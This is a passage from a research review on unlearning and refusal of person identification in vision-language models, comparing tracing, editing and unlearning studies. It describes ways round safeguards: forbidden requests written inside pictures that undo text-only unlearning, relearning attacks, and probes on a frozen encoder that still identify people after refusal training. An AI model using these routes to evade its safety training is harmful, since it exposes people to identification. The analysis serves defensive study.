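The overlap in a module $M$ is the cosine similarity between the two lists of values for its weights:

$$\rho(M) = \cos\!\left( F_M^{(\text{knowledge})},\, F_M^{(\text{visual})} \right)$$

If a module has two weights, with importances of 9 and 1 for knowledge and 1 and 9 for vision, the overlap is 18/82, or about 0.22. If the importances are 9 and 1 for both knowledge and vision, the overlap is 1.

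The overlap was highest in the vision encoder and the projector, lower in the backbone's attention and lowest in its MLPs. Ko and colleagues conclude that the MLPs are the safest place to edit. This is reasonable, but the overlap doesn't measure storage. It is a cosine, so multiplying all the importances for knowledge by 1,000 would leave it unchanged. A module's overlap could therefore be high or low regardless of how much the module matters to identity.

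Some of the difference between modules probably comes from LLaVA's design. The encoder never receives the question, so it processes a portrait the same way whether the user asks about hair or home town. The backbone's MLPs also process the words of the question, which differ between the two sets, so their overlap would probably be lower even if they stored nothing about the person.

### Editing only those layers

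Ko and colleagues used these findings to design an unlearning method called PAVA. It ranks the backbone's MLPs by their indirect effect at the visual tokens, selects as many as a quarter of the number of layers, and trains only those. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this selects layers 7 to 13. Two goals guide the training. The first is to make the correct answers about the forgotten people less likely than they were before:

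$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\!\left[ \log \sigma\!\left( -\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(a \mid I, q)}{p_{\theta_0}(a \mid I, q)} \right) \right]$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before unlearning, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the answer becomes less likely, but its gradient shrinks once the answer's probability is far below its starting value. This makes training more stable than maximising the model's error.

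The second goal is to preserve vision. Before unlearning, the model answers questions about the hair, clothing and background in the same portraits, and PAVA then trains it to keep giving those answers. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{NPO}} + \lambda L_{\text{anchor}}$$

with $\lambda = 3$ in the main experiments. PAVA needs no retain set, which is useful because a company that has to delete one person's data may no longer have, or be allowed to keep, everyone else's.

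The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B after unlearning 5% of the people. Correctness is the percentage of answers that reveal a true fact, so a good method lowers it for the forget set and keeps it high for the retain set.

| Method | Uses a retain set | Forget-set correctness | Retain-set correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 84.0 | 83.4 |
| Gradient difference | Yes | 54.0 | 87.9 |
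| KL minimisation | Yes | 72.0 | 83.7 |
| Neuron pruning (MANU) | Yes | 46.0 | 45.7 |
| Gradient ascent | No | 40.0 | 61.2 |
| NPO on the whole backbone | No | 60.0 | 73.5 |
| PAVA | No | 36.0 | 74.9 |

Gradient ascent maximises the error on the forget set. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set, and KL minimisation keeps the model's answers on the retain set close to its original ones.

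PAVA caused more forgetting than any other method in the table and lowered the retain-set score by 8.5 points. Its results were weaker in other tests. Forget-set correctness fell from 72 to 46 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 80 to 62 in Qwen3-VL-8B. When Ko and colleagues tried to remove 10% of the people from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, forget-set correctness fell from 89 to 73.

These figures are rough. Five percent of the benchmark is 25 people, and every forget-set score in the table is a multiple of 2, which is consistent with 50 graded answers. With 50 answers, the standard error of PAVA's 36% is about 7 points. Ko and colleagues ran each experiment only once. Their grader, another language model, counts an answer as correct if it shares any specific fact with the true one, such as the country, so a model that had never trained on these people would sometimes be marked correct by luck. Without a score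 for such a model, it is unclear how much of the remaining 36% is knowledge that PAVA failed to remove.

Ko and colleagues tested whether the choice of layers mattered by applying the same forgetting loss, without the visual anchor, to different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's backbone.

| Weights updated | Forget-set correctness | Retain-set correctness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 83.4 |
| Whole backbone | 60.0 | 73.5 |
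| MLPs with the highest indirect effect | 50.0 | 76.8 |
| MLPs in the middle of the ranking | 66.0 | 72.3 |
| MLPs with the lowest indirect effect | 16.0 | 17.2 |
| Randomly chosen MLPs | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Attention layers around their peak | 74.0 | 76.5 |

Only updating the MLPs with the highest indirect effect allowed substantial forgetting without serious damage. The two models with the lowest forget-set scores had lost most or nearly all of their ability to answer the questions, whoever was in the picture. This collapse might have happened because the other sets include layers 0 and 1, which PAVA always leaves out. A gentler update to the same layers might also have done less harm. The table includes no update to the encoder or the projector, so it can't show whether the backbone is a better place to edit than the encoder.

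Another experiment supports the idea that faces and names depend on partly different layers. Ko and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 forget people first by name and then by face. When they limited each update to the layers identified by the matching name or face trace, correctness on portrait questions about the people to be forgotten fell from 72 to 38, while correctness on text questions about retained people barely changed, from 36 to 34. When they updated the whole backbone both times, correctness fell only from 72 to 64 on the portrait questions and halved from 36 to 18 on the text questions.

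### Teaching some of the people again

An unlearned model may still hold knowledge that doesn't show up in its answers. Ko and colleagues checked for this with a relearning test, in which they retrained each unlearned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 10%, 20% or 30% of the forgotten people and measured how much correctness rose for the other forgotten people. If retraining on some people also brings back facts about the others, the model still held those facts after unlearning.

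Averaged over the three levels, retraining raised correctness by 19.7 points after gradient ascent, 8.7 after NPO on the whole backbone, 4.7 after gradient difference, 4.3 after KL minimisation and 2.3 after PAVA. Gradient ascent and PAVA therefore differ greatly in how much knowledge retraining recovers, although their correctness in the earlier table was similar, at 36% to 40%. Retraining on 30% of the people brought back 30.4 points after gradient ascent, but only 2.9 after PAVA. There was less to recover after KL minimisation because the model had kept most of its knowledge.

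However, the attack was small. Thirty percent of 25 people is seven or eight, and a change of 2 or 3 points corresponds to about one answer. Ko and colleagues say the test doesn't certify removal. It also measures only whether the model gives the facts again, so it can't show whether the vision encoder still distinguishes the forgotten faces.

### Where fine-tuning could write

Ko and colleagues taught the model these people with LoRA, a common and inexpensive kind of fine-tuning. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two much smaller matrices, $A$ and $B$, called an adapter, so that the new weights are

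$$W' = W + BA$$

Fine-tuning can change a module only if the researcher adds an adapter to it. A module without one has the same weights in the original and fine-tuned models, so transplanting them would produce no gain.

It is therefore crucial which modules had adapters, and Ko and colleagues don't specify this for the fine-tuning that taught the model about the people. For the unlearning methods they compared with PAVA, they placed adapters on the attention and MLP layers of the backbone. If they did the same when teaching the model about the people, the encoder didn't change, and all the new knowledge had to be in the backbone before tracing began. The transplant could still show how that knowledge divides between MLPs and attention, but there would have been none to find in the encoder.

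If the encoder did stay frozen, it must already have distinguished the invented faces well enough for the backbone to attach facts to them, as in the toy model with Ana and Ben. Removing the facts from the backbone would then leave the encoder still able to tell the faces apart.

It is also unclear whether the model learned faces at all. The benchmark gives each person a single training portrait, so the model could learn to recognise that photograph by its background or clothing. Liu, Dou and colleagues included a second set of portraits with changed poses and angles to test for this, but Ko and colleagues' main results are for the original portraits.

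The questions also limit what these results show, because they ask for linked facts, such as where someone lives or what they do. A model could answer them by connecting the portrait directly with a city, without producing a name. So the results do not locate name association, the ability that matters most when someone photographs a stranger and wants to know who it is.

### When the encoder can learn too

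Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *MMUNLEARNER*, used the same benchmark but updated the encoder, the projector and the backbone while the model learned the people. They also had a narrower goal. They aimed to remove the model's link from a portrait to the facts about that person while keeping its ability to answer when a user types the person's name.

Their method, also called MMUnlearner, chooses individual weights instead of layers. For each weight, it compares the squared gradient on two sets of questions. The target set $T$ contains questions with portraits of the people to forget. The preserved set $P$ contains text questions about those same people and both kinds of question about everyone else. The mask is

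$$m_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \left( \partial L_T / \partial \theta_j \right)^2 \ge \left( \partial L_P / \partial \theta_j \right)^2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and each training step changes the weights by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \left( m \odot \nabla L_{\text{forget}} - \nabla L_{\text{retain}} \right)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists weight by weight. The mask limits only the forgetting. A weight with a squared gradient of 0.09 on the target questions and 0.04 on the preserved ones takes part in it, while a weight with the opposite values changes only to protect what the model should keep.

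Huo and colleagues then repeated the unlearning on LLaVA-1.5-7B, updating different parts of the model. The table gives percent accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The last column covers questions with pictures of real celebrities, whom the model was supposed to remember.

| Part updated | Forgotten people, with portrait | Forgotten people, text only | Retained people, with portrait | Celebrities, with picture |
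|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 38.4 | 45.2 | 47.4 |
| Backbone and projector | 30.4 | 33.4 | 43.2 | 46.5 |
| Vision encoder | 33.6 | 33.0 | 42.4 | 38.3 |
| All three | 31.2 | 34.2 | 44.2 | 46.7 |

Changing only the encoder produced almost as much forgetting as changing the backbone and projector (12.2 points against 15.4), but it reduced accuracy on celebrities by 9.1 points. Huo and colleagues attribute this loss to their mask, which selected encoder weights without protecting knowledge of real people. A better mask might make encoder updates less harmful.

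As with Ana and Ben, an edit to either the encoder or the backbone could stop the model from linking a portrait to the right answer, wherever the facts were stored. Finding that both edits had this effect would not show that both components stored knowledge of the people.

In the table, updating only the encoder lowered accuracy on text questions about the forgotten people from 38.4% to 33.0%, which is hard to explain because text questions never pass through LLaVA's encoder. Text accuracy for retained people stayed at 37.5%, as expected. Huo and colleagues do not discuss the drop. Unless their text test also included some kind of image, something in the evaluation was inconsistent. The unexplained drop of 5.4 points is larger than the 3.2-point difference between the two kinds of update on portraits.

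### The best layer to edit

Even a successful edit in the right place is weak evidence of where a fact was stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with GPT-J, a text-only language model. For 652 facts the model knew, such as the location of a university, they used causal tracing to measure how much each layer's MLPs contributed. They then edited one layer's MLP at a time to make the model give a false answer, and checked whether the edit worked better in layers where the trace was stronger.

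Hase and colleagues found that stronger traces did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, the default for the editing method they used, stronger traces went with slightly less successful edits (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the trace for the particular fact raised this to 94.8%. They also tried erasing facts instead of replacing them, which is closer to unlearning. Across all their variants and editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points of the variation.

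The weight-editing experiments suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override information accumulated in others. The main editing method succeeded in almost every layer tested.

This doesn't contradict Ko and colleagues' layer ablation. Hase and colleagues compared traces of different facts, whereas PAVA uses one ranking of layers for everyone. When Ko and colleagues traced four other groups of 25 people in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, three groups gave the same seven layers as the original group, and the fourth differed by one layer. The ranking evidently depends on the model rather than the person. In GPT-J, too, some layers were much better to edit than others, whatever the fact. PAVA's layers may be good to edit for the same reason, and tracing may have found them because the layers it ranks highest happen, on average, to be good ones to edit.

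*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) gives a reason to prefer editing one location over another even if both edits change the answer. It distinguishes the stage at which a model looks up a fact from the later stage at which it extracts the fact for its answer. The paper hypothesizes that editing the later stage is less robust because the fact is still in the model's internal vectors, and an attacker could find another way to extract it.

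Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by deciding in advance which weights will store the knowledge. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) did this with text-only models. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups, and training on each group could change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then ran current unlearning methods and checked which weights changed. The methods did well judged by the model's answers, but they mostly missed the weights that stored the knowledge, and attacks could bring it back. When the researchers specified the correct weights, even a simple method removed the knowledge robustly.

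Researchers could apply the same design to a multimodal model by teaching it about one group of people through adapters in the encoder only and about another group through adapters in the backbone only. A tracing or transplant method that can locate identity should then give different results for the two groups.

### Tracing real people and places

Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, traced answers about real people and places, including film directors and landmarks. Adding noise to all 576 visual tokens disturbed LLaVA so much that restoring a component rarely brought the answer back, so they changed the question instead. For a photograph of the Space Needle with the question "Which city is this building located in?", they replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal". The question no longer depended on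 the picture, and "Seattle" became an unlikely answer.

Restoring the MLPs in layers 1 to 4 had the largest effect in LLaVA-7B, while the important MLPs in its text-only counterpart were in layers 4 to 7. Basu and colleagues also found that the information reached LLaVA's early layers mainly through the last 36 or so visual tokens, and that attention in layers 16 and 17 later carried it to the end of the question.

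Layers 1 to 4 come well before the layers 7 to 12 that Ko and colleagues found for faces, but fall within the range they found for names. This may be because Basu and colleagues replaced words. The corrupted run contains a written name, which the early layers process, and restoring those layers removes the name's influence. If so, their trace shows where the backbone works out what "this building" refers to rather than where it recognises the building.

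Basu and colleagues then built an editing method, MultEdit, which changes one matrix $W$ in an early MLP. Let $k$ be the matrix's input at the last word of the phrase "this building", and let $z$ be an output that would lead the model to the right answer. MultEdit looks for a matrix that turns $k$ into $z$ while staying close to the original. The solution is

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{(z - Wk)\, k^{\top}}{\lambda + \lVert k \rVert^2}$$

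where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method resists change. For another input $k'$, the output changes in proportion to $k \cdot k'$. The edit therefore also affects similar questions and has little effect on dissimilar ones.

MultEdit raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.07 to 0.82 on about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly, many of them about well-known people and places. The probability was 0.76 on reworded versions of the questions, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell by only 1.5%. MultEdit did about as well at adding facts about rare landmarks. Edits to the backbone alone can evidently add new facts about what is in a picture. Given Hase and colleagues' results, though, this doesn't show that the backbone stored the old facts in the edited layer.

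### What this implies for celebrities

The synthetic people differ from the celebrities in earlier sections because CLIP never trained on captions naming them, while its training had already linked many celebrities' faces with their names. An experiment in which a backbone learns new people from a few questions each therefore can't show how much that earlier training helps the model identify a celebrity.

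Ko and colleagues note a related limitation. The people in their study have tidy profiles, whereas facts about a real person recur across the web in many forms, so knowledge of that person may be less concentrated in a few layers. They used celebrities only to check for side effects. After PAVA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers about the celebrities overlapped with the correct text almost as much as before (the score fell from 0.418 to 0.408).

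The backbone probably stores the linked facts for celebrities too, since it can produce them without a picture. Recognition, however, depends at least partly on the encoder, because Cai and colleagues changed what LLaVA writes about a celebrity by editing only the encoder.

Repeating the transplant for a celebrity would also be difficult, because the test needs an earlier version of the model that lacks the knowledge. The model before fine-tuning serves this purpose for a synthetic person, but a celebrity would require a version whose encoder had never trained on captioned photographs of that person and whose backbone had never trained on text about them. LLaVA has no such version, because CLIP and Vicuna were already trained when its developers combined them.

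## What do refusal training and language-only unlearning change?

Developers can train a model to decline to name people even if they don't know where it stores the names. Language-only unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself but, like refusal training, leaves the vision encoder unchanged. Researchers mostly test both methods by asking the model questions, and the answers often don't show whether the knowledge is gone or the model has only stopped using it.

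### How GPT-4V handled requests to identify people

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes one such refusal policy. OpenAI trained GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepted images, to refuse when a user uploaded a picture of a person and asked who it was, or uploaded two pictures and asked whether they showed the same person. The policy therefore covered face discrimination as well as names. OpenAI tested it on photographs of celebrities, members of Congress, and employees, who represented private individuals. GPT-4V refused more than 98% of the time, and OpenAI reported that it could steer the model's accuracy to 0%. These figures are three years old, and newer assistants may follow different rules.

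An accuracy of 0% may look like proof that the model can't recognise anyone, but it is really a sign of refusal. OpenAI's accuracy tests offered five possible answers, so a model that recognised nobody and always guessed would be right about 20% of the time. Let $\rho$ be the share of requests that a model refuses and $r$ the accuracy it would have if it answered them all. If it refuses equally often whether or not it recognises the person, its measured accuracy is

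$$A = (1 - \rho)\, r$$

When $\rho$ is 1, $A$ is zero whatever $r$ is. $r$ was probably well above chance for famous people. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*, GPT-4 could recognise prominent people such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not people with few pictures online.

The same article mentions another safeguard, blurring faces in images. A strong enough blur destroys the details of a face before the image reaches the encoder, so no part of the model can recover them, whereas refusal training leaves those details available inside the model.

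The policy disadvantaged blind users. Be My Eyes, which builds tools for people with impaired vision, tested an assistant based on GPT-4V with a group that grew from about 200 people to 16,000. Testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of the faces of people they met, people in social media posts and themselves, information a sighted person gets by looking. OpenAI planned to allow descriptions that didn't name anyone, and hoped blind users would someday be able to identify people too.

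Refusing to identify anyone also blocks harmless questions. OpenAI left open whether a model should name public figures such as Alan Turing from a picture. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Person identification evaluations*, a user objected that the rule against identifying people applied even to dead public figures. Someone replying asked who would decide which people were prominent enough, and argued that refusing to identify anyone was simplest.

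The system card doesn't mention captions, so it's unclear whether repeating a name printed under a photograph counts as identification. OpenAI noted that geolocation could expose someone who wants to keep their location private, but its list of refusals covers only questions about people. OpenAI found that in most cases GPT-4V could at best identify the city.

### What a refusal leaves in place

*AIM* (2026) reports a pilot experiment showing that a refusal doesn't prove a model has lost knowledge. It kept the weights of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B fixed and added a perturbation to the picture, trained to make the model answer "I don't know" to four questions about the person's identity. Both models also refused most other identity questions about the same picture, while their answers about its visible content stayed largely intact. Because the weights were unchanged, both models would still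 give their earlier answers to the original picture.

To show that a model has unlearned something, researchers have to meet Cai and colleagues' higher standard and compare it with a model that never trained on the forgotten data. The comparison model wouldn't score zero on questions about a person, because it could guess some of the facts. Researchers need its score to judge a low score after unlearning.

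### Sixty invented people

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, using a benchmark called IDUnlearn-Bench. It covers 60 synthetic identities, each with 25 attributes and about 24 images, including six pictures of the face, four fingerprints and a set of documents. The researchers fine-tuned models on 10,050 questions about these people, had the models forget one or five of the 60, and tested them with 4,860 probes, 81 for each person, which fall into four families.

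| Task family | What the model has to do | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute access | State a fact about a person, given their name, face or fingerprint | 2,520 |
| Identity access | Name the person, given a fact, a document or a picture | 1,320 |
| Identity binding | Say whether two observations belong to the same person | 480 |
| Identity reconstruction | Combine clues to work out a related person or a relationship | 540 |

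Attribute access roughly measures knowledge of linked facts, identity access measures knowledge of names, and part of identity binding resembles telling faces apart. An answer counts as correct if it contains the expected text.

Sun and colleagues tested seven unlearning methods on six models: three sizes of Qwen3-VL, two of LLaVA-1.5, and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. Several common methods barely worked. On Qwen3-VL-8B, attribute access for five forgotten people was 98.57% before unlearning, 97.14% after NPO and 91.90% after gradient ascent. R2MU lowered it to 8.57%, but also lowered access for the retained people to 8.23%, so it had erased nearly everything the model had learned about anyone.

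The method of Huo and colleagues separated forgotten from retained people most clearly. It uses a mask to limit forgetting to weights that matter more for the target questions than for the others. Sun and colleagues tested the mask on the backbone, on the encoder and on both, but they report no masked runs for Llama. The table gives percentages for Qwen3-VL-8B after it was trained to forget five people. The last two columns cover the people it was supposed to remember.

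| State of the model | Attribute access | Identity access | Binding | Reconstruction | Attribute access, retained | Binding, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never taught | 8.10 | 13.64 | 0.00 | 28.89 | 7.66 | 0.00 |
| Before unlearning | 98.57 | 70.00 | 65.00 | 71.11 | 100.00 | 52.27 |
| Language-only mask | 14.29 | 20.00 | 77.50 | 33.33 | 64.03 | 30.23 |
| Vision-only mask | 19.52 | 15.45 | 10.00 | 31.11 | 62.81 | 5.68 |
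| Both masks | 20.95 | 22.73 | 35.00 | 33.33 | 65.06 | 15.23 |

Outside the binding test, the language-only and vision-only masks gave similar results, not far above those of a model that had never learned about these people. The identity access scores, 20.00% and 15.45%, differ by only five answers out of 110. In the binding test, the model matched 31 of 40 pairs of observations after language-only unlearning, more than before unlearning, but only four after vision-only unlearning. This is what one would expect if language-only unlearning left the encoder able to match people and vision-only unlearning destroyed that ability.

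### Why the binding result is weaker than it looks

Vision-only unlearning affected retained people as well as forgotten ones. Binding for the retained people fell from 52.27% to 5.68%, below the 10.00% for the forgotten people. Language-only unlearning lowered binding for the retained people to 30.23%. Each mask also reduced the model's attribute access for the retained people by more than a third.

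The binding test also contains only matching pairs, so the right answer is always yes. To measure whether a model can tell people apart, researchers would need

$$D = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{same person}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{different people})$$

but the test measures only the first term. A model that answers yes to everything scores 100% even though its $D$ is zero. LLaVA-1.5-7B did exactly this before it had learned about any of the 60 people, so Sun and colleagues exclude the LLaVA models from their conclusions about binding. Qwen3-VL-8B had the opposite habit and scored 0% before it was taught, with its original encoder intact. The 10.00% after vision-only unlearning could therefore mean that the model had gone back to answering no, whatever its encoder could still distinguish.

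The result also depends on the model's size and the number of people to forget, as the binding percentages for the forgotten people show.

| Model | People forgotten | Before unlearning | Language-only | Vision-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 1 | 25.00 | 25.00 | 75.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 1 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 100.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1 | 37.50 | 25.00 | 62.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 5 | 42.50 | 92.50 | 70.00 |
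| Qwen3-VL-4B | 5 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5 | 65.00 | 77.50 | 10.00 |

When the models were made to forget one person, vision-only unlearning left more binding than language-only unlearning at every model size. With five people, vision-only unlearning left less binding in two models, and neither method had any effect in the third. Each one-person result is based on only eight questions, so these results are weak evidence that language-only unlearning removes more binding, but they do give reason to doubt that the gap between 77.50% and 10.00% holds generally.

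Another problem with the vision-only scores is that accuracy fell on text questions, which bypass the encoder, as it did in Huo and colleagues' encoder-only results. A third of the attribute questions identify the person by name in text. Before unlearning, Qwen3-VL-8B answered all but three of the 210 attribute questions about the five people correctly, so it must have got at least 67 of the 70 text questions right. If unlearning had changed only the encoder, those answers would have stayed correct and attribute access could not have fallen below 31.9%, but Sun and colleagues report 19.52%. They also report that vision-only unlearning on LLaVA-1.5-13B preserved 73.91% of the text answers that had been correct, when it should have preserved them all. Either the updates reached weights outside the encoder or there was an error in the evaluation, and Sun and colleagues don't explain which.

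Sun and colleagues take the changing order of the masks as a sign that identity knowledge isn't concentrated in either the language or the vision side. Their training set-up rules this out for facts about these 60 people. Unlike Huo and colleagues, who let the encoder learn, they froze the encoder and the projector and taught the model about the people only through adapters in the backbone. All the new facts therefore had to be in the backbone, even if changing the encoder could later stop the model from recalling them when shown a picture.

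### Other routes to the same person

The benchmark gives stronger evidence that language-only unlearning can block one way of recalling a fact while leaving another available. Sun and colleagues tested person-attribute pairs that each Qwen3-VL model had known in both directions before unlearning. After language-only unlearning of five people, the 8B model gave the attribute when asked about the person for 4.00% of these pairs, but still named the person from the attribute for 60.00%. The smaller Qwen3-VL models showed the same pattern, while LLaVA-1.5-7B showed the reverse.

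After language-only unlearning, a model can also still recall facts about a person from their face when it can no longer recall most of them from their name. In Qwen3-VL-2B, 24.64% of the previously known attributes remained accessible from the name, 40.58% from a fingerprint and 55.07% from the face. At least one of the three cues still worked for 71.01% of the attributes, compared with only 24.64% in the 8B model.

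Some of the correct answers that survive may be guesses. Across the masked runs, at least one route still produced the correct gender in every case and the correct medication in 98.67% of cases, but the correct identity number in only 30.67%. The correct answer about medication is "None" for 41 of the 60 people, so a model can give it without retaining any information about the person.

### Text-only unlearning of harmful answers

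Unlearning takes fewer resources if the developer can train on text alone. The vision encoder doesn't process text, so gradient-based training on text leaves it unchanged, and text-only unlearning is always language-only. Language-only unlearning can also use pictures if the developer freezes the encoder and trains the backbone.

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, tested whether text-only unlearning carries over to pictures. Their target was harmful answers, not knowledge of people. They trained only the backbones of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 with the loss

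$$L = -0.5\, L_{\text{harm}} + L_{\text{refuse}} + L_{\text{utility}}$$

The first term makes harmful answers less likely, the second teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, and the third keeps its answers to ordinary questions close to the original ones. In LLaVA-1.5, the share of picture-based attacks that produced a harmful answer fell from 75.69% to 7.52% on one test set and from 37.5% to 1.79% on another, according to an automatic safety classifier. Accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures stayed at about 68%.

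When Chakraborty and colleagues trained on attacks with pictures instead, success rates on the same two test sets fell only to 28.47% and 21.03%, and training took more than six times as long. They attribute the weaker result to the narrow range of attacks in that training set, so it isn't evidence that pictures are worse training data in general.

In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach with three models that combine pictures and text in different ways, and also tested whether training on pictures carries over to text. They describe the transfer as incomplete and dependent on the model's design. In LLaVA-1.5, attacks using harmful pictures succeeded 0.4% of the time after text-only unlearning, while attacks using harmful text succeeded 13.9% of the time after picture-based unlearning. But writing a forbidden request inside a picture recovered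 58% to 69% of the behaviour that text-only unlearning had suppressed. They conclude that the method may mainly change when a model refuses.

### Why identity is different

A model can avoid harmful answers by not producing a certain type of content. The backbone writes that content whether the request arrives as text or as a picture, so training on text can plausibly reduce it in both cases. With identity, the content itself is acceptable. A model that has to forget where a singer was born must lose the connection between the singer and the town, while still being able to name the town in other answers. A face and a name may reach that connection by different routes.

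Ko and colleagues' tracing experiments suggest that names and faces take different routes through LLaVA-1.5's language backbone, because the two had their largest effects in different layers. Text-only unlearning could therefore block the route from the name but leave the route from the face mostly intact.

In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with facts about 250 real people, landmarks, organisations and other entities that the models could recognise both by name and by picture. Each of their 11,906 questions about the forgotten entities has one version with the name and one with a picture. They used either text or pictures to train Qwen3-VL-8B to forget, and tested it with pictures that weren't used in training. The table gives accuracy in percent when training could change all of a model's weights. DPO trains the model to prefer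 a false statement to the true one, and refusal training teaches it to answer with phrases such as "I don't know".

| Method | Training data | Forgotten, asked by name | Forgotten, asked by picture | Retained, asked by picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.1 | 82.6 | 80.8 |
| Gradient ascent | Text | 55.1 | 74.2 | 63.8 |
| Gradient ascent | Pictures | 66.8 | 52.4 | 61.5 |
| DPO | Text | 58.9 | 75.8 | 72.9 |
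| DPO | Pictures | 68.4 | 56.0 | 70.8 |
| NPO | Text | 49.8 | 71.0 | 68.9 |
| NPO | Pictures | 62.9 | 45.2 | 66.1 |
| Refusal training | Text | 52.9 | 72.6 | 71.7 |
| Refusal training | Pictures | 64.3 | 48.8 | 69.9 |

Text-only unlearning did not carry over well to questions asked with a picture. After NPO on text, accuracy on the forgotten entities fell by 35.3 points when the question gave the name, but by only 11.6 when it came with a picture. In one example, the model had to forget that Taylor Swift was born in West Reading. When a question named her, it said it didn't know the exact location, but when shown her picture, it answered "West Reading".

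Even the 11.6-point drop probably overstates the effect, because accuracy on picture questions about the retained entities fell by 11.9 points in the same run. With gradient ascent, DPO and refusal training, the drop for forgotten entities was also smaller than for retained ones or about the same. So text-only unlearning mostly made the model somewhat worse at picture questions in general. Training on pictures was far more selective. With NPO, it lowered accuracy by 37.4 points for forgotten entities and 14.7 for retained ones.

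Similarly, a model trained to refuse when it reads a name doesn't reliably refuse when it gets a picture of the same person. OpenAI measured its refusal rate of more than 98% on requests with pictures, which is much stronger evidence that the model follows a rule about pictures than a similar rate on typed questions would have been.

The better results with pictures don't show that the backbone was the right place to intervene. Liu, Chen and colleagues let training change all the weights in these runs, and only training on pictures could have altered the encoder. The study's questions also cover linked facts, so they don't measure whether the model can still name the person in a picture.

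Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, did test names. They taught Gemma-3-4B to name 100 synthetic people from either pictures or written descriptions of their appearance. To make the model unlearn a name, they trained it further with a different name for the same person. Unlearning worked poorly when the original training used descriptions and the new training used pictures, or the other way round. This test is closer to naming a stranger in a photograph, but each synthetic person also has a distinctive hairstyle, outfit and background, so the model may have learned to link the name to those instead of the face.

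## Can an unchanged encoder still be used to identify people?

Refusal training and language-only unlearning change the backbone's weights. The vision encoder comes before the backbone, so it computes exactly the same vectors for a photograph as it did before, and anything else that relies on those vectors keeps working. A model with encoder $E$, projector $P$ and backbone $B$ answers a question $q$ about a photograph $x$ with

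$$A = B_\theta\big(P(E(x)),\, q\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the backbone's weights. A face classifier $h$ attached directly to the encoder computes

$$\hat{y} = h(E(x))$$

Only the first equation contains $\theta$, so changing $\theta$ can alter the answer $A$ but never the prediction $\hat{y}$.

Suppose an assistant can name 100 politicians, and a researcher has 20 photographs of each. The researcher trains a linear probe on the encoder's vectors for ten photographs per person and keeps the other 1,000 for testing. The assistant correctly identifies the person in 640 of the test photographs, and the probe does so in 870. The developer then trains the backbone to forget all 100 people while keeping the encoder frozen. The assistant now identifies the person in only 12 of the test photographs, but the probe still identifies the same 870.

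An unchanged encoder is no better at recognising people than it was before the unlearning, so if it gave two politicians nearly identical vectors then, it still does. The argument covers only the encoder's own output. If the developer also trains the projector, a classifier that reads the visual tokens may stop working. If training can change every weight in the model, the argument doesn't apply.

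### Where the names come from

Identifying people this way requires the encoder or its vectors and a source of names. Labelled photographs work for anyone the encoder can tell apart from others, famous or not. A paired text encoder, like the one that let CLIP name most of the celebrities in Rubab and colleagues' test, needs only a list of candidate names, but it works only for people whose names it learned from captions.

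The same applies to places. GeoCLIP predicts locations from the output of a frozen CLIP encoder, so unlearning in the language backbone of an assistant that uses the same encoder would not affect GeoCLIP.

### Text, vectors or weights

Whether anyone can take advantage of an unchanged encoder depends on what the developer gives them access to.

| What outsiders receive | Can they attach a classifier to the encoder? | What language-only unlearning can prevent | Can the developer withdraw the encoder? |
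|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers from a hosted assistant | No | Naming in the assistant's answers | Yes, by replacing it on the server |
| Image vectors from a service | Yes, using the vectors | Nothing | Yes, but customers keep the vectors they already have |
| The model's weights | Yes | Naming in the new version's answers | No, copies remain in circulation |

With a hosted assistant, the vectors never leave the company's servers, so users can't train a probe on them. Language-only unlearning could be enough in this case if it reliably stops the assistant from naming people. Sun and colleagues assume similar access in their benchmark, where the adversary can question the model but can't inspect it. But users can still ask about the picture. After language-only unlearning, Qwen3-VL-8B still matched most pairs of observations of the same person, although that test was flawed. The company's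 staff and anyone who steals the weights can also access the encoder directly.

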